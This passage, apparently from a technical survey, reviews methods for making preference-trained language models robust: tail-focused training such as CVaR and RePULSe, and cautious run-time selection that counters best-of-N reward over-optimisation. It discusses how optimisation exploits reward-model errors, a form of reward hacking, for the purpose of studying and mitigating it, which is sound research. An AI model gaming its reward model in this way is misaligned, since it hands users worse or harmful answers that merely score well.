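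The developer should choose the radius δ using held-out data that differ from the training data in the way they expect deployment to differ, such as data from the latest months, another language or a new pool of annotators. The labels need to be cleaner than the training labels, since a test set with the same errors would favour a policy that had learned them. The developer trains with δ = 0 and several larger values, repeats each run with a few random seeds, and picks the smallest radius beyond which results on the shifted data stop improving by more than the spread between seeds. They then need a second shifted set to confirm the choice. In the DPO runs by Mandal and colleagues, the best radius was 0.4 on one unfamiliar test set and 0.8 on the other. TPO makes the search harder because it has three radii, and trying four values for each gives 64 combinations.

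If the radius is too small, the weights stay nearly equal and the policy performs like ordinary DPO on the shifted data. A useful check is the effective number of comparisons in a batch, 1/Σqᵢ². For the four-comparison batch, it is 3.9 at τ = 5 and 2.0 at τ = 1. If it stays close to 1, each update mostly depends on one pair and the radius is probably too large. Too large a radius can also make predictions drift towards 50% and results vary widely between seeds. In the reward models above, the standard error rose from 0.5 to 4 points between δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.4, while average accuracy fell by 12 points.

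Before choosing a radius, the developer can ask new annotators to judge the hundred or so comparisons with the highest losses. If they mostly confirm the recorded choices, the policy has failed to learn something from these comparisons, and upweighting them should help. If they mostly reverse the choices, the developer should correct the labels or use Dr. DPO. An even split points to a real difference in preferences, in which case collecting more comparisons from people on each side would help more than any change to the loss.

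## Training against the worst responses instead of the average

Reweighting comparisons changes what a policy learns about people's preferences, but the policy still maximises an average over its own responses, which can be high even if a few responses are very harmful. The methods below give those responses more influence on training, either by limiting harm directly or by optimising CVaR, the average score of the worst α fraction of responses.

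### How safe responses offset harmful ones

A common way to limit harm, introduced for language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023), uses two learned scores. The reward r measures helpfulness. The cost c measures harm, and a response counts as unsafe if its cost is above zero. Ideally every response would have to meet the limit, but nobody can guarantee that for every possible text, so the method limits the average cost instead:

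maximise E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ 0.

Suppose 97% of a policy's responses have a cost of −2 and the other 3% are severe, with a cost of 50. The average cost is −0.44, so the policy meets the limit of 0, and it could give severe responses up to 3.8% of the time and still meet it. If further training makes the harmless responses even more guarded, so that their cost falls to −4, the permitted rate of severe responses almost doubles to 7.4%, even though the added caution makes nobody safer.

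The training procedure makes this worse. It maximises E[r] − λE[c], raising the weight λ while the average cost is above zero and lowering it while the average is below. If a policy stays under the limit, λ therefore falls towards zero, and harmful responses end up with almost no penalty.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces c with max(c, 0), so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. In the example above, the average of max(c, 0) is 1.5 whether the harmless responses have costs of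 −2 or −4. With a finite λ, though, RePO still allows a harmful response if its reward is high enough.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the policy probably meets the limit on average cost. This accounts for error in estimating the average, but low-cost responses can still offset high-cost ones.

Chittepu and colleagues compare the whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. Let Q(q) be the cost at quantile q, so that Q(0.95) is the cost that only 5% of responses exceed. They require

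∫₀¹ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_π(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where κ is the required improvement. They report less harmful answers than Safe RLHF with competitive helpfulness. But the formula counts only improvements. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 0 in 90% of cases and 5 in the rest, and the new policy has costs of −3 and 20. The integral is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, although the worst tenth is now four times as bad, and it would still be 2.7 if those responses cost 2,000. An average limit would at least notice that. Chittepu and colleagues also allow different weights for different quantiles, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reduce the integral to zero here.

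### Training on the worst part of each batch

Chaudhary and colleagues optimise the tail of the reward itself, without a separate cost model. Each iteration of their method, risk-averse RLHF, has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of B prompts and sample one response to each.
2. Score the responses with the reward model.
3. Keep the B₀ responses with the lowest scores.
4. Run the usual PPO update on those responses only.

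The restriction comes in gradually. B₀ equals the full batch of 128 for the first 30 iterations, then shrinks at a constant rate until it reaches αB, 95% of the way through training. It falls to 52 for film reviews (α = 40%, 194 iterations) and to 26 for toxic comments (α = 20%, 288 iterations). The full restriction therefore applies for only the last 10 or 15 iterations.

One reason for the slow start is that a policy trained only on its failures gets few examples of success, and the gradient can even vanish. The standard estimate of the CVaR gradient gives each kept response a weight proportional to R − q, where R is its score and q is the score at the edge of the tail. If responses either pass or fail and 30% of them fail, then at α = 20% every kept response has failed and q equals the failing score. All the weights are therefore zero, and the policy learns nothing, even though 70% of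 its responses passed.

Using fewer responses also makes each update noisier. Going from 128 responses to 26 raises the standard error of an average by a factor of about 2.2, if the kept responses vary as much as the rest. At α = 1%, a batch of 128 would leave only one or two responses, and keeping 26 would require a batch of 2,600.

Chaudhary and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, and continuing Wikipedia comments and web text without toxicity. Most runs used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and one used GPT-J, with 6 billion. They report both average and tail scores for two single runs:

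| Task and model | Prompts | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-J | All | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | Most negative | −1.51 | −1.11 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | All | 4.29 | 4.58 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | Most toxic | 2.44 | 2.83 |

With GPT-2 and three random seeds, the tail score rose from −1.16 to −0.44 on film reviews and from 1.69 to 2.06 on Wikipedia comments. The first difference is only about two standard errors, but the second is clear. Fluency fell slightly. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts good human text less well, rose from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

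The average improved along with the tail, which is unexpected for a method that trades average performance for protection in the tail. Perhaps the model had the most left to learn from the hard prompts. The "tail" here also consists of the prompts with the worst text, so these results don't show how often the policy gives a rare bad response to an ordinary prompt. The same classifiers supplied the training reward and scored the results, so the experiment could not detect over-optimisation. In one published sample, a reviewer calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The classifier gave this continuation a high score, although it makes the review strange.

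### Using a threshold instead of a ranking

Liu, Wu and colleagues avoid ranking by using the threshold form of CVaR given earlier, which is the maximum of η − E[max(η − Z, 0)]/α over all thresholds η.

For example, five responses to one prompt might score 8, 7, 5, 1 and −6, with α = 50%. At η = 5, two responses fall below the threshold, by 4 and 11. The average shortfall over all five is 3, so the expression equals 5 − 3/0.5 = −1. It equals −1.8 at η = 1 and −1.4 at η = 7, and no threshold gives more than −1. This maximum is the average of the worst two and a half responses: (−6 + 1 + 2.5)/2.5 = −1.

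Each response then has its own value,

u = η − max(η − Z, 0)/α,

and the average of these values is the CVaR. For the five responses, u is 5, 5, 5, −3 and −17. Subtracting the average shows which responses the update encourages and which it discourages. The table compares this with ordinary training and with a simple form of hard selection, which keeps the worst three responses and subtracts their average. It leaves out the KL penalty.

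| Score | Ordinary training | Worst three only | Threshold form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +5 | unused | +6 |
| 7 | +4 | unused | +6 |
| 5 | +2 | +5 | +6 |
| 1 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| −6 | −9 | −6 | −16 |

Under the threshold form, the response that scored −6 dominates the update, and nothing trains the policy to prefer an 8 to a 5. Hard selection encourages the response that scored 1 because it beats the average of the three it keeps, even though it is worse than the average of all five. Chaudhary and colleagues use a value network to predict a separate baseline for each prompt, which largely avoids this problem when low scores come from hard prompts. The problem can still occur when low scores come from unlucky responses to ordinary prompts.

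The right threshold η differs between prompts, so Liu, Wu and colleagues train a small network to predict it. Training raises η when fewer than α of the responses score below it and lowers η when more do. In the example, 40% of the scores are below η = 4, so η rises, and 60% are below η = 6, so η falls. They prove that training converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but the resulting policy may not be the best one. They use the method to train one policy for a whole range of α.

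### Caution at every token

A risk measure can be applied at each token instead of once to the whole response. Suppose a response has two steps, and each has a 50% chance of going wrong, which subtracts 10 points. The total is 0, −10 or −20, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. At α = 50%, the CVaR of the whole response is −15. A nested risk measure averages the worst half of the outcomes at each step, which gives −10 for each step and −20 in total.

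Nested measures are more cautious because the adversary gets a new budget at every token. Even a level of 99% per token lets the adversary make a 100-token response up to 2.7 times as likely, and a level of 95% raises that limit to 169 times.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, build such a measure into DPO. With M for the usual DPO margin between the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l, their loss is

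−log σ(M − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)]), where D(y) = Σₜ Φ(log[π_ref(z) / π(z)]).

The sum runs over the positions in the response, and z is a possible next token drawn from the reference policy. Φ is the risk measure, such as CVaR. If Φ were the average, D would be the sum of the KL divergences at each position, as in the earlier method TDPO.

The "risk" in this loss is the risk of drifting from the reference model. No term measures harm, and a token on which the policy and the reference model disagree may well be harmless. The loss also falls when the policy drifts more along the preferred response, since D(y_w) enters with a plus sign inside σ. Zhang and colleagues introduce a second version that blocks the gradient through D(y_w) to make training more stable.

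The experiments used GPT-2 Large trained on film reviews and Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters trained on dialogues. The risk-aware versions generally predicted preferences at least as well as TDPO while staying closer to the reference model. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rates were 55.7% for the second risk-aware version, 52.2% for the matching version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. But the judge, apparently an older open model with 12 billion parameters, rated most of these small models above GPT-4, so the win rates are weak evidence of quality. Overall, the results are better evidence that the method limits drift than that it prevents rare harmful answers.

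### CVaR over uncertain rewards

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, use CVaR to account for error in the estimated reward as well as unlucky outcomes. They treat each comparison as a vote on whether a response is better than average, and represent the evidence with a Beta distribution that narrows as votes accumulate.

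Suppose response A won both of its comparisons and response B won 90 out of 100. Maximum likelihood would give A an infinite reward, because it never lost. A uniform prior instead gives A an estimated 75% chance of beating an average response, with a standard deviation of 19 points, and B an 89% chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The reward is the logarithm of the odds, so A gets about 1.1 and B about 2.1.

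In the full method, one network predicts the two parameters of the Beta distribution, and a second learns a mean and a spread for the reward at each step. The policy then maximises the CVaR of its total reward, which penalises actions with uncertain rewards. The second network's loss is the squared difference between a randomly drawn reward and a corrected version of it. As written, this loss shrinks the spread towards zero as the corrections converge, regardless of the number of votes. Any remaining spread would have to come from stopping the corrections early or from dropout.

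The clearest results come from simulated robots. In one test, a four-legged robot could take a short route through a region with unpredictable movement or a longer, safer one. The total rewards were:

| Method | Average | Worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | −1,583 | −2,922 |
| Beta prior, average objective | −1,768 | −2,635 |
| Uniform prior, CVaR objective | −2,061 | −2,577 |
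| Beta prior, CVaR objective | −1,896 | −2,215 |

Both parts of the method helped in the worst cases. Together they improved the worst tenth by 24% and lowered the average by 20%.

Xu, Yue and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, on preferences that put safety first. They report fewer harmful answers than with ordinary RLHF on 280 test prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They attribute this to harmful sentences being rare in the data and therefore uncertain. By the same reasoning, the policy would also avoid good answers that are unusual.

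### Searching for failures too rare to sample

All the methods that train on sampled responses can directly lower the probability of a bad response only if the policy produces it. If the policy produces a bad response once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 128 responses will include one about once every 78 iterations, and even less often as training succeeds.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find such responses. They define a target distribution

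target(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y)/τ).

This is the same tilt towards low rewards that the adversary penalized for shifting the reward uses, but applied to the policy's own responses. The factor π keeps the search on responses the policy might give. If a response with a reward of −5 has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and all others have a reward of 2, then at τ = 1 the bad response makes up about 10% of the target.

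Nobody can sample from this target exactly, so the method, RePULSe, approximates it:

1. Sample responses from the policy and compute an ordinary reinforcement learning update.
2. Sample other responses from the second model, called the proposal.
3. Weight each of these by its target probability divided by its probability under the proposal, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Add a term to the update that lowers the policy's probability of the weighted responses.
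5. Train the proposal to match the target, which moves as the policy changes.

The proposal's training loss heavily penalises missing any kind of bad response in the target. If the search found only one kind, training would not correct the others.

In a small test, DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a swear word or similar output. Ordinary training lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward as ordinary training.

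They then trained two models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. One had 135 million parameters and gave responses of up to 20 tokens; the other, a Llama model, had 1 billion parameters and gave responses of up to 100. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a very low threshold. For both models, RePULSe produced bad responses less often than the alternatives at a given average return, although for the smaller model this advantage appeared only where bad responses were already rare. It also seemed to resist an automated attack better, though that test used only ten prompts.

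RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step. To account for this, the comparison gave every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe updated the policy half as often. With a weaker KL penalty, when the policies were further from convergence, ordinary training with twice as many updates did much better. The tests also provide little evidence about extremely rare failures. Even over ten runs, the evaluation of the smaller model covered 500,000 responses, which would probably miss a one-in-a-million failure. If the policy starts out very safe, the proposal may get too little signal to learn from. If the proposal does learn well, the developer has a model trained to produce harmful text, which Zhao and colleagues warn could do damage if someone stole or released it.

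### How tail training goes wrong

Tail training often has too few samples for its stated risk level. With 16 responses to a prompt and α = 1%, only about 15% of groups contain any response from the worst 1%. A method that trains on the lowest-ranked response in each group always has something to train on, but its real level is about 6%. A learned threshold avoids this bias but doesn't supply the missing responses. A developer should log how many tail responses each update uses and how many different prompts they come from. If there are only a handful, the options are a larger α, more samples or a learned search.

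The reward model may also be least reliable on the lowest-scoring responses, which matter most in tail training. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is terrible, and the reward model gives the terrible responses and 1% of the good ones the same very low score. Then about 91% of the lowest-scoring responses are good, and tail training mainly teaches the policy to avoid good responses. Reading a hundred of the lowest-scoring responses before training would reveal this problem.

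Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analyze how much a small α magnifies such errors. In their bound on total regret, the term for ordinary sampling noise grows like 1/√α. The term for deliberately flipped labels grows like 1/α, which is the largest factor by which CVaR can multiply the weight of a single outcome. At α = 5%, these factors are 4.5 and 20. To limit the damage, they give less weight to comparisons in directions where the reward estimate is still uncertain, because false labels do the most harm there.

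Some prompts have no bad responses. The worst answer to a question about the capital of France may be correct but curt. A method that computes CVaR separately for each prompt still trains against that answer, and RePULSe's target still puts extra weight on it. Zhao and colleagues briefly tried a target that contains only responses below a fixed reward, which would leave such prompts alone. It performed worse, perhaps because the proposal has nothing to learn from when no sample is bad enough. Ranking responses across prompts can also skip harmless cases, but only if scores for different prompts share a zero point, which comparisons don't provide. The cost model that Peng and colleagues use gets its zero point from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. With a penalty of max(c, 0), a curt but correct answer isn't penalized, and the policy can reserve caution for prompts where something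 can go wrong.

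## Choosing cautiously among sampled responses at run time

Many deployers cannot retrain the policy, often because they can only use it through a paid interface. They can still sample several responses to each prompt, score them with a reward model and pick one, usually the highest-scoring (best-of-N). But a larger N also raises the chance that the reward model overrates one of the samples, so a deployer can spend more on computing and get worse answers.

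### Why more samples can hurt

Suppose 10% of a policy's responses to a question are correct, and 1 in 10,000 is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above every correct one. All other wrong answers score below the correct ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if the N samples include at least one correct answer and no overrated one:

| N | Chance of returning a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
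| 10 | 65% |
| 66 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

Beyond about 23,000 samples, best-of-N does worse than a single random response, even though the reward model misjudges only 0.01% of responses.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a paper by some of the researchers behind χPO, prove a general version of this. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N samples, so no response becomes more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most N. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound used for the χ² penalty, the average reward error of the chosen responses is then at most ε√N, where ε is the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. Up to constants, and once N is large enough, the regret against a policy with coverage coefficient C is at most

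R C log(R/ε) / N + ε√N,

where R is the range of the reward. The first term covers the chance that the samples include nothing good enough, and it falls as N grows. The second covers overrated responses, and it rises.

At the best N, this bound shrinks like ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also show that for every N, there is some problem on which best-of-N does no better than this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The best N depends on C and ε, which vary from prompt to prompt and are values the deployer rarely knows.

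### A limit that applies to every selection rule

A better rule can improve on best-of-N, but only up to a point. For any selection rule, even one with unlimited samples, Huang and colleagues prove that there are cases with regret of at least

¼ √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this equals 0.125. The result holds for C from 16 up to the largest value the reference policy allows.

Drawing more samples from the policy gives no new information about true quality. Suppose the reward model gives every response the same score but may be wrong about one group of responses, which makes up 1/C of the reference policy's output. An error of ε√C on the whole group is consistent with a root-mean-square error of ε, because (1/C) × Cε² = ε². The group could therefore be better or worse than the rest by ε√C. A rule that avoids the group loses ε√C if the group is better, and a rule that always picks from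 it loses about as much if the group is worse. Choosing between the two rules by coin toss still loses about half that amount in either case.

This limit is proportional to ε, so if a better reward model cuts ε to an eighth, the limit also falls to an eighth, while the best-of-N guarantee falls only to about a quarter.

### Linear weights and rejection sampling

Huang and colleagues reach the limit, up to a constant factor, with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It applies the χ² penalty without any training, by sampling from the policy that would maximise average reward minus that penalty. In this policy, each response's reference probability is multiplied by

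w = max(r − t, 0) / β,

where t is a cut-off that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under the KL penalty, the multiplier would instead be proportional to exp(r/β). The method has four steps:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off t at which the average of w over these responses is 1.
3. Go through a set of sampled responses one by one, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (highest possible score − t)/β.
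4. Return the first response accepted.

The procedure needs only samples and scores, so it works even when the model's probabilities are hidden. In the theoretical version, the method draws fresh samples for step 3 and returns one more random response if none of them is accepted. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the samples from step 1 and fell back on best-of-N in that case.

The difference between the two weightings is largest for rare responses with high scores. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses with scores between 0 and 10, and β = 0.5. The cut-off t is then almost exactly 3:

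| Response | Reference probability | Score | Probability with exponential weights | Probability with linear weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3 | 0.5% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 4 | 1.7% | 59.9% |
| C | 9.99% | 5 | 4.2% | 39.9% |
| D | 0.01% | 10 | 93.6% | 0.14% |

Exponential weights make D more than 9,000 times as likely as before, and linear weights make it 14 times as likely. If D is worth 0 and the other scores are right, the exponential policy averages 0.3 and the linear policy averages 4.4. If D is worth 10, the exponential policy averages 9.7 and the linear policy still averages 4.4.

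Linear weights also need far fewer samples. Here M is 14, so the method accepts B 14% of the time, C 29% of the time and D always. It draws 14 responses on average to accept one, while rejection sampling with the exponential weights would take about 9,400. In general, the number of samples grows like R/β for linear weights and can grow like exp(R/β) for exponential ones.

The regret bound has the same three terms as χPO's: ε√C, βC and ε²/β. It holds for every N above roughly R/β times a logarithmic factor. Once N is that large, more samples only bring the output closer to a fixed policy, whereas best-of-N keeps moving towards the extreme scores. Huang and colleagues note that quality can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound guarantees. The deployer also has to choose β, and the ideal value again depends on C and ε.

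### When linear weights are too cautious

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH) and college multiple-choice questions (MMLU), with several small policies and four reward models. They compared it with best-of-N at N = 8,192. For Mistral-7B, the changes in accuracy relative to a single random response, in per cent, were:

| Reward model | GSM8K, linear weights | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, linear weights | MATH, best-of-N |
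|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | +4.2 | −12.1 | +10.3 | −20.1 |
| Gemma | +25.4 | +22.5 | +46.2 | +47.5 |
| Llama | +57.3 | +58.3 | +129.6 | +133.1 |
| ArmoRM | +53.2 | +63.7 | +91.4 | +102.1 |

The standard errors are about 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 12 on MATH. With OpenAssistant, the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this drop. With ArmoRM, the largest, caution lowered performance on GSM8K by about ten points. Huang and colleagues examined ArmoRM's scores for a different policy's answers to one GSM8K question and found that the highest-scoring correct answer ranked above every wrong one. When that happens, choosing the highest-scoring answer is safe, and drawing more samples can only help.

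The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage, because it used the best β for each case but kept N fixed at a very large value. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N with a well-chosen N performs about as well. They attribute this to the tasks, in which every answer is either right or wrong. If 10% of responses are correct, a policy that gives only correct answers makes each of them ten times as likely, and a few dozen samples are usually enough to find one. The theoretical advantage of linear weights appears when the target policy makes a few excellent responses far more likely than the rest. A small test on open-ended chat prompts was too noisy to show a difference.

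### Penalising unfamiliar responses

The χ² penalty treats all rare responses alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this makes the penalty too conservative. They instead lower each response's score by an uncertainty estimate specific to that response.

Their method, caution, reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards a system for reaching situations it predicts badly. Yu and colleagues take the reward model's internal features at one layer, T(x, y), and train a small network P to predict them from the prompt and response. The training data are the policy's own responses to ordinary prompts, with no quality labels. P should then be accurate on typical responses and inaccurate on strange ones, so the effective reward is

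r(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

The deployer returns the response with the highest effective reward. Computing the penalty takes about as much work as scoring the response.

They sampled from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used the OpenAssistant reward model as the scorer, and trained P only on responses to GSM8K training questions. They then tested the method on GSM8K and on two datasets that P had not seen, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy at the best N and then at N = 512, in per cent:

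| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K at N = 512, cautious selection raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. The paper's text describes accuracy as rising steadily with N, but 81.1% is 1.5 points below the peak, so the method reduced over-optimisation without removing it.

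On the two transfer datasets, the penalty alone beat the combination, so including the reward model's score made selection worse. An uninformative score would leave accuracy unchanged as N grows, but on BigBench-Hard accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, so the reward model's top-ranked responses were nearly always wrong. A pessimistic correction relies on the score being useful on typical responses. When it isn't, a deployer does better to drop or replace the reward model than to subtract a margin from its score. Even on GSM8K, most of the improvement came from the penalty. In a separate test of different mixtures, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with the reward alone, 79.8% with the penalty alone and 81.0% with the best mixture.

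It is less clear what the penalty detects. Yu and colleagues show two examples, each from a pool of 1,000 responses. In one, the penalty moved the reward model's top-ranked response, a long answer that contained a reasoning error and ignored the required format, to 996th place. In the other, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Part of the gain may therefore come from preferring a familiar format, and a simple format check might achieve some of it. Like the uncertainty estimates used in training, the penalty can miss a wrong answer in a familiar style and lower the rank of an unusual but excellent one.

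In two further tests, P's prediction target and size both affected the results. When P had to predict the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger P predicted the reward model's features about twice as accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also predicted the features of strange responses well.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N in a simple linear model, where the reward model is exactly right about some features of a response and can be arbitrarily wrong about the others, which do not affect true quality. Caution's advantage grows at least as fast as √(log N). The proof requires the penalty to pick out the misleading features, which is the main difficulty in practice. The experiments used one policy and mostly one old, small reward model, so they do not show whether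 caution would help with a scorer like ArmoRM, for which plain best-of-N already worked well.

### Adapting to each prompt

Linear weights helped with a poor reward model but reduced accuracy with a good one, so a fixed degree of caution will be wrong for some prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) sets the degree of caution for each prompt from the distribution of its response scores.

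They rescale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and model the gap between a response's score and the maximum as

P(gap ≤ u) = u^(1/κ).

About 63% of responses score within 0.1 of the maximum at κ = 5, compared with 10% at κ = 1 and 1 in 100,000 at κ = 0.2. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues used the term in its usual sense, which cannot apply to a score with a fixed maximum.

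To estimate κ, the method sorts the N scores and compares the gaps of the top K with the gap of the next one:

κ̂ = (1/K) Σ log(gap of response K+1 / gap of response i).

With K = 2 and top scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, κ̂ is 1.26. With top scores of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, it is 0.03. The method converts this estimate into a number between 1 and 2,

a = 1 + κ̂ / (κ̂ + κ₀),

and samples one of the responses with weights [1 + (a − 1) r/λ]^(1/(a−1)). As a approaches 1, these become the exponential weights exp(r/λ), and at a = 2 they are linear. With κ₀ = 0.1, the two examples give a = 1.93 and a = 1.23. In the main experiments κ₀ was the median estimate across prompts, so half the prompts had a above 1.5.

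The justification is an approximate regret bound. When many responses score near the maximum, choosing among them gains little, and steep weights mainly add exposure to the reward model's errors. When high scores are rare, linear weights hardly favour them, so the method needs steeper weights to gain anything. But the reward model usually has the least evidence for rare high-scoring responses, which are the reason for the χ² penalty. The estimate of κ describes the shape of the scores, not their accuracy. An easy question with many correct, high-scoring answers would also get a large κ.

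The formula also leaves out the cut-off t. This doesn't change the probabilities under exponential weights, because subtracting a constant from every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, but it changes them greatly under linear weights. In the four-response example, with scores and β both divided by 10, the weights 1 + r/λ would give A a probability of 52% instead of 0%. The cautious end of Best-of-Tails is therefore much closer to the reference policy than InferenceTimePessimism is at the same setting.

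In tests on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with up to 1,024 samples, Hsu and colleagues report that the accuracy of best-of-N often rose and then fell, while that of linear weighting levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than linear weighting and did not decline. They saw the same pattern on general instructions with a learned gold reward. If their linear baseline also omitted the cut-off, it was weaker than the method Huang and colleagues proposed. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate of κ is noisy below about 50 samples, and that scores with several separate peaks can distort it. A response with a perfect score makes the formula infinite, so implementations must handle that case separately.

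### Choosing N from labelled examples

A deployer who can obtain some true quality scores, for example from an expensive judge, can look for the best N directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their method for this HedgeTune. It replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among the reference policy's responses. Best-of-N returns a response at percentile u with density N u^(N−1), so if q(u) is the average true quality at that percentile, the expected quality is

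∫₀¹ q(u) N u^(N−1) du.

HedgeTune sets the derivative with respect to N to zero, which gives

∫₀¹ q(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0,

and solves this numerically. In the example at the start of this section, where the top 0.01% of scores belong to wrong answers and the next 10% to correct ones, the solution is N = 66.

Expected quality can have both a peak and a trough as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one of the two for any bounded true reward. Suppose the only correct responses are those between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-N then gives a correct answer 61% of the time at N = 3, about 5% at N = 50 and 99% at N = 5,000. The claim does hold for best-of-N if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Computing the whole curve of expected quality against N is safer than solving for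 a single N, and it requires no extra labels.

Most of those labels should go to high-scoring responses. In a pool of 10,000 responses to one prompt, the highest-scoring response in a random draw of 1,000 is among the pool's top 50 more than 99% of the time, so a judge who labels those 50 covers nearly every response the rule would return.

The method can also tune a softer rule that samples among the N responses with exponential weights. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a proxy they had made misleading for the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned rule achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N. In a second test, they used small reward models trained the way Coste and colleagues trained theirs, some with flipped labels. Where over-optimisation appeared, tuning found settings at or near the peak in true reward. When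 the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was to ignore it and sample from the reference policy.

HedgeTune finds one setting for all prompts. That setting applies only to the policy, reward model and mix of prompts used for calibration, and it has no statistical guarantee.

### Is best-of-N really suboptimal?

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) disputes how much the negative results about best-of-N matter in practice. Block also worked on InferenceTimePessimism and caution, so the paper partly reassesses his own earlier work.

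Sriraman and Block object to how Huang and colleagues measure error and success. Doubling every score changes a reward model's squared error, but best-of-N still picks the same response. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons, which provide no true numerical reward to measure that error against. Sriraman and Block therefore measure error by how often the reward model and the true preference disagree about two random responses from the reference policy. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the chosen response beats a random one from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

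Under these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both win rate and number of samples, while InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse. This is probably because linear weights depend on the size of the gaps between scores, while the win rate depends only on their order. If a reward model scores a clearly better response only slightly above the rest, best-of-N still picks it, but linear weights barely favour it.

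Best-of-N still over-optimises under these measures when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises any probability a response receives beyond M times its probability under the reference policy, and prove that the variant remains optimal without getting worse as N grows. The deployer then has to tune the strength of the penalty instead of N.

The two analyses suit different purposes. A win rate counts narrow and catastrophic losses equally, so a rule that gives dangerous advice 5% of the time can score as well as one that is slightly dull 5% of the time. Sriraman and Block show that a small comparison error does not guarantee a high average reward. For a chat assistant judged by comparing answers, best-of-N with a tested, moderate N is a reasonable default. Where a single bad answer can do serious harm, the size of the reward error matters, and the limits Huang and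 colleagues proved still apply.

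## Measuring what protection costs in average quality

A cautious method usually gives up some average quality to make bad outcomes rarer or milder. The amount it gives up is the gap between the average quality of its policy and that of the best ordinary policy the developer could have trained with the same data and computing power. Comparing one cautious policy with one ordinary policy does not measure this gap, because either may have been poorly tuned.

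### Drawing the frontier

The developer trains policies at several levels of caution, including none, and scores each on its average and tail quality. The developer can discard any policy if another does at least as well on both scores and better on one. The remaining policies form the frontier.

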